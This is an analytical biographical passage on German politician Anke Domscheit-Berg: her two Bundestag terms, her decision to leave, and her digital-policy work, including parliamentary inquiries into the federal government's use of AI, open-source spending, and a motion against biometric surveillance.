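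Domscheit-Berg stayed with the Left Party. For the next two months she and the 27 others who stayed were unattached members. They could still speak in debates and put individual questions to the government, but they had no vote in committees. They also could not submit minor inquiries, the written sets of questions that had become her main tool, because only a parliamentary group or 5% of the Bundestag's members can submit them.

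On 2 February 2024 the Bundestag recognised the Left Party's 28 members as a group (*Gruppe*), and Wagenknecht's ten as another. Both could again table bills, motions and inquiries and vote in committees. But a recognised group has only the rights that the Bundestag grants it. The Left Party received less money and speaking time than it had as a full parliamentary group, could submit only a limited number of minor inquiries a month, and was no longer entitled to chair committees. These losses affected it more than they would have affected a governing party, which can get information from its own ministers.

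The Left Party's leaders called on those who had left to give up the seats they had won under the party's name. The constitution left them free to refuse, and the same freedom had allowed Domscheit-Berg to sit in parliament for a party she did not belong to. As a Pirate she had objected to voting as a bloc, a view that is hard to reconcile with the claim that a seat belongs to the party. But she had told voters in 2017 that she was not a member, while people who voted for the Left Party's lists in 2021 had no warning that some of the candidates would start a rival party.

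### Why she stopped after two terms

Domscheit-Berg's decision not to stand again was public by August 2024. She explained it in an interview with the computer magazine *c't* as she left parliament, saying she believes that "no one should serve more than two terms". She said that long service spoils people and is therefore bad for parliament too. In her view, members are so overworked and so absorbed in the world around the Bundestag that they risk losing touch with ordinary life, which they need to know at first hand to make good policy. She said they also get used to their privileges. She added that she meant no offence to those who stay longer.

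Privileges are a better argument for a term limit than overwork. Habits build up over the years, and leaving is one way to break them. But a newcomer is overworked from the first month, probably more so than a colleague who already knows which papers to skip. Shorter hours or more staff would reduce overwork more directly than replacing the members.

A term limit also deprives parliament of expertise. A member who has questioned ministries for eight years knows which answers are evasive and what officials said the last time, and the officials do not leave after two terms. Domscheit-Berg gave some evidence for this objection in her own interview. She blamed the failures of German digital policy partly on a lack of digital knowledge at the very top of government, and said that federal officials had repeatedly praised the professional quality of her inquiries. If such knowledge is so scarce,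 it seems odd to make members who have it leave after a fixed time.

She could reply that she learned her subject at Accenture, McKinsey and Microsoft before she entered parliament, and that a place that opens up every eight years can go to someone else with similar experience. Leaving after eight years works better for consultants and writers, who can return to their old work, than for nurses or machinists. The argument also depends on parties using the free places to bring in experts.

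Experience with compulsory term limits in the United States is not encouraging. The political scientist John Carey and three colleagues surveyed American state legislators in 2002 and found that those under term limits spent less time on their constituents, and that their chambers had lost influence to the governors. The first finding contradicts the hope that limits keep politicians close to ordinary people. But a member who cannot run again has less reason to court local voters, and Domscheit-Berg, who won both her seats through a party list, had never depended on local voters in the same way.

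*Das Parlament*, the Bundestag's weekly newspaper, interviewed Mario Brandenburg, a Free Democrat who, like her, was leaving after two terms and favoured term limits.

When Domscheit-Berg decided in August 2024 to give up her seat, she seemed unlikely to keep it anyway. The Left Party had won only 2.7% in the European election that June, and hardly anybody expected it to recover as it did. In February 2025 it won 8.8% nationwide, enough for a parliamentary group again, and 10.7% in Brandenburg, according to Wikipedia. In 2021 a smaller share, 8.5%, had earned it two seats there, so another second place on the state list would probably have kept her in the Bundestag. She could not have known this when she made her decision, so the timing does not show whether she was acting on principle.

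Her mandate ended on 25 March 2025, when the new Bundestag met for the first time, with Gysi presiding as its longest-serving member. Donata Vogtschmidt, a newcomer whom *Das Parlament* described as still looking for role models in parliament, took over digital policy in the Left Party's new parliamentary group. Domscheit-Berg had told the Bundestag that she would remain active in the party and in digital policy. She told *c't* that she first wanted some sleep and time for her friends, family, garden and cats. She then planned to return to freelance writing and talks, mostly on digital policy, and could imagine doing some consulting.

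## Work as digital policy spokesperson, 2017 to 2025

In both her terms, Domscheit-Berg was the Left Party's spokesperson on digital policy and its lead member on the Bundestag's digital committee. The parties' lead members and the chair agree on the committee's topics and which experts it will hear, so even a small opposition party has some say. In her first term she was also a deputy member, or substitute, on the Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, which brought together members of parliament and outside experts. The commission and two other expert bodies made recommendations on grading the state's AI systems by risk, and she spent much of her second term trying to find out whether the government had followed them.

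### How a minor inquiry works

In a minor inquiry, her main tool, the questioners usually make their political case in a preamble and then list their questions. The president of the Bundestag forwards it to the government, one ministry gathers contributions from the others, and the government replies in writing. The Bundestag then publishes the questions and answers together in a numbered paper. There is normally no debate or vote. The rules of procedure give the government two weeks to reply, but it can ask for longer. The Bundestag printed one of her inquiries about AI on 18 April 2023 (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), and the government replied on 16 May.

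Members may demand information about "specifically designated areas", according to *Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz bei der Beantwortung von Kleinen Anfragen* (2021), an inquiry by the liberal FDP into the use of AI to answer inquiries. Domscheit-Berg's questions were very specific. An authority can just answer yes when asked whether it uses AI responsibly, but if she asks for the department, purpose, training data and risk class of every system, it has to fill in a table, and readers can see which cells it left empty.

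The government must answer inquiries truthfully and, in principle, completely. It may withhold information whose release would endanger the welfare of the state, or deposit a classified answer that only authorised people can read. Members cannot use an inquiry to make the government change a policy or hand over its files. A parliamentary group can challenge a refusal before the Federal Constitutional Court, but this is slow, and asking again is usually easier.

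### AI in the federal authorities

Domscheit-Berg and her colleagues asked the federal government for a list of the AI systems in all ministries and the authorities below them, and it replied in January 2022 (paper 20/430). They wanted to know what each system did, which data it had been trained on, whether it made decisions without a human, who had built it and what it had cost. They also asked whether authorities had used a risk class model, which sorts systems by the harm they could do so that the more dangerous ones face stricter conditions. A program that identifies fish species would rank near the bottom of such a model, and one that influences asylum decisions near the top.

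The government replied that authorities had used no such model in the large majority of cases. Some of the exceptions it listed rested on a misunderstanding. For example, the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health institute, gave its risk classes as "freshly infected" and "infection more than six months ago". These are a program's results about patients and do not show how much harm the program could do if the results were wrong.

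The questioners followed up that summer, remarking that whoever had answered evidently did not know what a risk class model was. Bundesregierung (2022) replied that it did know, but that authorities were still testing what AI could do, most systems were not fully automated, and the uses were too varied for a single model. This is reasonable for some entries on the list. A formal risk assessment would have added little to a research project that tested whether software could identify the types of wood in paper and other fibre products. But the government also said that the test phase would show which systems needed a risk model, although such a model is meant to show this before a system affects anybody.

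The second full answer, in May 2023 (paper 20/6862), had a column for risk classes based on the EU's draft Artificial Intelligence Act. The federal government reported that the Robert Koch Institute and the medicines regulator, among others, now put systems in the lowest class. The federal tax office did the same for one of its programs, but noted that the classification could not be final while the Act was still a draft. This was progress compared with 2022, although the authorities had classified their own systems.

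The questioners had also added data protection and energy as topics. They asked whether authorities had respected purpose limitation, the rule that an authority may use personal data only for the purpose it collected them for. Most authorities answered with a word or two, such as "purpose-bound" or "freely usable", which outsiders could not check. In the entry for software that searches hand luggage for weapons and explosives, the government marked the data as purpose-bound, although it wrote that it did not know which data the manufacturers had used.

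The tax office replied that its computing centres ran on green electricity but recorded consumption only monthly and for each centre as a whole, so nobody could tell how much power a single AI system used. The Robert Koch Institute had not recorded energy use for the systems it described and noted that it was not required to. The questioners wanted the government to make manufacturers declare their models' energy use and emissions, and to consider these figures in its own purchasing.

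In the third inquiry they asked again, and added questions about copyrighted training material and about the wages and working conditions of people who help train AI systems. They also asked authorities to name their risk model explicitly instead of just pointing to the AI Act, as in 2023. Bundesregierung (2024) replied in July (paper 20/12191). When asked for the results of the two-year test phase, its timetable and any reports, it wrote about AI's "immense potential" and said it was still examining how the Act would affect the administration. It gave no date for a risk model.

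The column on full automation in the 2024 list is also hard to trust. Customs officers were testing a program that estimates how relevant a report of suspected money laundering is. The list describes the program as only assisting analysts and not as an automated procedure, yet marks it as making fully automated decisions. It marks two other programs the same way, a chatbot that picks prepared answers and a customs program that decides whether two records in a security check belong to the same person, although a mistake by the customs program could matter far more to the person concerned.

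None of Domscheit-Berg's three inquiries directly asked authorities whether they had tested a system for discrimination, although she warned in all three preambles that training data often contain social prejudices, and in 2023 and 2024 accused the government of using AI without protecting people from discrimination. The question would have been relevant to the migration office, which reported in 2023 that it had software for marking passages in the transcripts of asylum hearings that officials might have to pass on to the security agencies. The office had trained the software on hand-labelled passages, and an applicant might reasonably ask whose hearings they came from and who labelled them.

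### Why the counts are hard to compare

The numbering in the first list reached at least 86, the second list had 95 entries and the third had 212. AI use in the administration probably grew quickly in those years, partly because of language models such as ChatGPT, but the entries are too uneven to show how quickly.

The first list had one entry for chatbots, but the government revealed in its follow-up answer that six were already running. In 2024 several chatbots had their own entries. The last entry in 2023 covered the weather service's many uses of AI, from short-term forecasts to climate models. Other entries described systems that nobody was using. The 2023 list included an agricultural research institute with the remark that it currently used no AI, and entry 198 in 2024 contained only the name of the finance ministry's budget department.

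Whole authorities also dropped out and reappeared. Customs and the Thünen Institute, which researches forests, farming and fisheries, both had entries in 2022 but none in 2023. In 2024 customs had ten and the Thünen Institute at least eight, so at least 18 of the 117 additional entries came from two authorities that had merely been missing the year before. One of the customs entries was a planned tool for recognising brand logos on goods. Customs had tested a similar tool earlier, and the government had said in 2022 that the test version was unsuitable for regular use.

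The government also left AI components inside ordinary products, such as firewalls, out of each list because it could not count them all. The Left Party later said that the lists showed over 80, over 100 and over 200 applications "in use", though "listed" would have been more accurate.

### What the government kept secret

In 2022 the government refused to describe the AI systems of the domestic intelligence service, but it listed some belonging to the Federal Criminal Police Office and withheld only two. In 2023 and 2024 it refused almost all information about the police and the intelligence services, even in classified form. It argued in 2023 that suspects might change how they communicate if they knew which products the agencies used. In 2024 it added that if a hostile service knew where an agency bought its data, it could falsify the data before the sale.

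These are serious reasons for hiding data sources and suppliers, but weaker ones for hiding the purpose of every system, since the government itself conceded that a purpose such as "image recognition" would surprise nobody. Customs openly described how it scores ships and containers for inspection and uses software to spot forged container seals, although smugglers could presumably use that information too.

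Parliament's committees should at least know about the security agencies' AI if the public cannot. Domscheit-Berg therefore asked in three of her inquiries how often the government had informed the responsible committees about it, and requested a breakdown by committee. The government never gave a number. It replied with the same sentence in August 2022, May 2023 and July 2024, saying that it reported to the committees continuously and as the occasion arose.

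### Open source and digital sovereignty

Another of her inquiries showed how much the government spent on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, use and change. The coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had promised in 2021 that the state would, as a rule, commission new software as open source. In the first part of its term, the government spent about €3.5 billion on software development and related services, of which about €18.6 million, or 0.5%, went to open source.

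The 0.5% figure is a share of spending, not of projects, and that spending includes services as well as new programs. A ministry that pays a firm to adapt an existing SAP system usually cannot publish the result, because SAP owns most of the code. The promise covered only new development, so a fair test would exclude such contracts. But even if they made up nine tenths of the spending, only about 5% of the rest would have gone to open source, too little to meet the promise of open source "as a rule".

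For Domscheit-Berg, who had worked for Microsoft, this was a question of digital sovereignty, a state's ability to run its computer systems without depending on suppliers it cannot replace or control. If a firm writes a closed-source program for a ministry and later doubles its maintenance price, the ministry must pay or replace the program. With open source, the ministry can give the work to another firm, and other authorities can use the program without paying for it again. The state still needs people who understand the code, and hiring them may be harder than buying a licence.

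She also argued that the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which protects government computers and warns the public about security holes, should be independent. The BSI answers to the interior ministry, which is also responsible for the federal police and the domestic intelligence service. Those agencies can use an unknown hole in a phone's software to read a suspect's messages, as long as nobody closes it. A BSI official who learns of the hole should have it closed at once, but the ministry has a reason to wait.

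The usual objection is that a minister who answers to parliament for an authority must be able to give it orders. Parliament could meet much of this objection by exempting only the BSI's technical judgements and its handling of security holes from the ministry's instructions. The coalition had promised to make the BSI more independent, but the office was still under the interior ministry when the coalition collapsed in November 2024.

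### The motion against biometric recognition

In a motion, members ask the Bundestag to adopt a position or to call on the government to act. The Left Party introduced a motion on the AI Act in the summer of 2023 (paper 20/7419), while the EU was still negotiating the text. The first signatory was Petra Sitte, for whom Domscheit-Berg had worked before her own election. Domscheit-Berg was the first signatory of the next motion, dated 20 March 2024, a week after the European Parliament passed the Act.

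*Anonymität erhalten* ("Preserve anonymity"; Domscheit-Berg, Sitte and colleagues, 2024) called for a ban on remote biometric identification in public places. Such systems identify people at a distance by their bodies or behaviour, typically by comparing faces in camera footage with a database. The proposed ban also covered identification by voice, gait and other features, as well as software that claims to recognise emotions. The signatories wanted a German law and an EU-wide moratorium.

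The AI Act already prohibits the police from identifying people in public in real time, except to find missing people, victims of crimes such as abduction, or people suspected of certain serious crimes, and to avert an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. Domscheit-Berg and her co-signatories argued that these exceptions left hardly any ban at all. They objected that mere suspicion was enough and that the police could obtain a judge's approval afterwards.

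Both points are correct but incomplete. The suspected offence must be on a fixed list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. The police may start without a judge's approval only in urgent cases. They must then request approval within 24 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data.

Their objection to the rules for recorded footage is stronger. The Act does not prohibit the police from running face recognition on recordings. They generally need approval for each search, but not when first trying to identify a suspect. If a camera recorded somebody throwing a bottle at a demonstration, the police could compare that person's face with a database without asking a judge. To find out where the person had been before, they would want footage of everyone else who was there.

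The signatories added that the Act does not define when real time ends, so the police might treat a recording as old after a very short time. The Act counts short delays as real time to prevent this, but it does not specify a number of minutes. The signatories considered the distinction between real-time and later identification misleading anyway, since both methods capture large numbers of uninvolved people and can discourage them from attending a demonstration. They also expected the police to want more cameras and longer storage once the recordings became so useful.

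The Act lets member states pass stricter rules, and the signatories asked the government to do so. Civil society groups had published an open letter with much the same aim on the day of the European vote. The motion turned that aim into a proposal the Bundestag could vote on. The signatories shrewdly drew on the governing parties' own statements. They quoted the coalition agreement, which rejected biometric recording for surveillance, and pointed out that members of all three parties had publicly called for tighter national limits.

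The exceptions provide the best argument against a complete ban. If a kidnapper has taken a child through a railway station, few people would want the police to leave the cameras unused. Supporters of a ban can reply that the system has to scan every passer-by to find the child, and that a state that has installed it for kidnappings will find other uses for it. This reply is more convincing the less one trusts later governments to keep to the list of exceptions, and Domscheit-Berg's experience in East Germany had given her little reason to trust them.

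The coalition never introduced the ban. In 2025, after a change of government, the interior ministry drafted laws that would let the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office use AI in investigations and train it on real data.

### Results of eight years in opposition

Opposition members rarely win votes, so they have to get results by putting pressure on others. Domscheit-Berg counts federal funding for repair cafés, where volunteers help people mend broken appliances, among her achievements. In 2024 the environment ministry started a €3 million programme for such initiatives. She had campaigned for this kind of support, but the governing parties passed the budget, and the repair movement had also lobbied them. She can fairly claim some of the credit, though it is impossible to say how much.

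She also claims credit for better reporting on the sustainability of the government's computer systems. One of her last inquiries, which the government answered three days before the February 2025 election, was on this subject. In the preamble to the Bundesregierung's *Klimawirkung und Monitoring der Nachhaltigkeit der IT des Bundes* (2025), she and her colleagues put data centres' share of Germany's electricity consumption at 3%. Her claim about reporting is plausible, because an official who has to fill in the same table every year, and admit each time that nobody measured the consumption, has a good reason to start measuring. But a 2023 energy efficiency law also required data centres to report their consumption, so the figures would probably have improved somewhat without her.

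The clearest change was the creation of a public register of the state's AI systems. In 2024 she asked whether Germany would set one up like the one in the Netherlands. The government replied that it was considering this as part of a pilot project called the "marketplace of AI possibilities", or MaKI. By November 2025 the marketplace was online and served as a register. Others, such as the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, had also asked for one. But the ministries had compiled the same list of AI systems for her three times, which gave them the material for a register and a good reason to want one.

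### The inquiries after her departure

After Domscheit-Berg left the Bundestag, Sonja Lemke and other members of the Left Party's new parliamentary group submitted another version of the AI inquiry, which Bundesregierung (2025) answered in November (paper 21/2892). The government now referred them to the MaKI register for the basic facts about each system, including its risk class. Anyone can consult it without waiting for an inquiry, but security agencies can keep systems out of it. The questioners described the register as voluntary and asked for a compulsory one. The government pointed to its existing rules on what authorities should enter.

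Lemke's group asked how each authority had examined the risk of discrimination and what it was doing to reduce it, a question that had been missing before. The group also asked again about the separate federal risk model, which Domscheit-Berg had been asking about since 2022. The government replied that this model was no longer to be expected because each authority now classified its own systems under the AI Act. A planned office to assess the security agencies' algorithms, which the government had already been considering in 2022, was still unfinished. The government also now withheld most information about the defence ministry's AI, although in 2023 it had described the ministry's software for predicting international crises.

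In 2026 Die Linke introduced two motions (papers 21/4758 and 21/4759). The first, *Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen* ("Take the social risks of AI applications seriously"), cited the three big answers Domscheit-Berg had obtained as evidence that AI was spreading through the administration. That summer Lemke, Donata Vogtschmidt and others submitted an inquiry about the government's own use of generative AI, after reading in the weekly *Die Zeit* that AI had written all of at least one of the digital minister's speeches. The government answered on 31 July (Bundesregierung, 2026).
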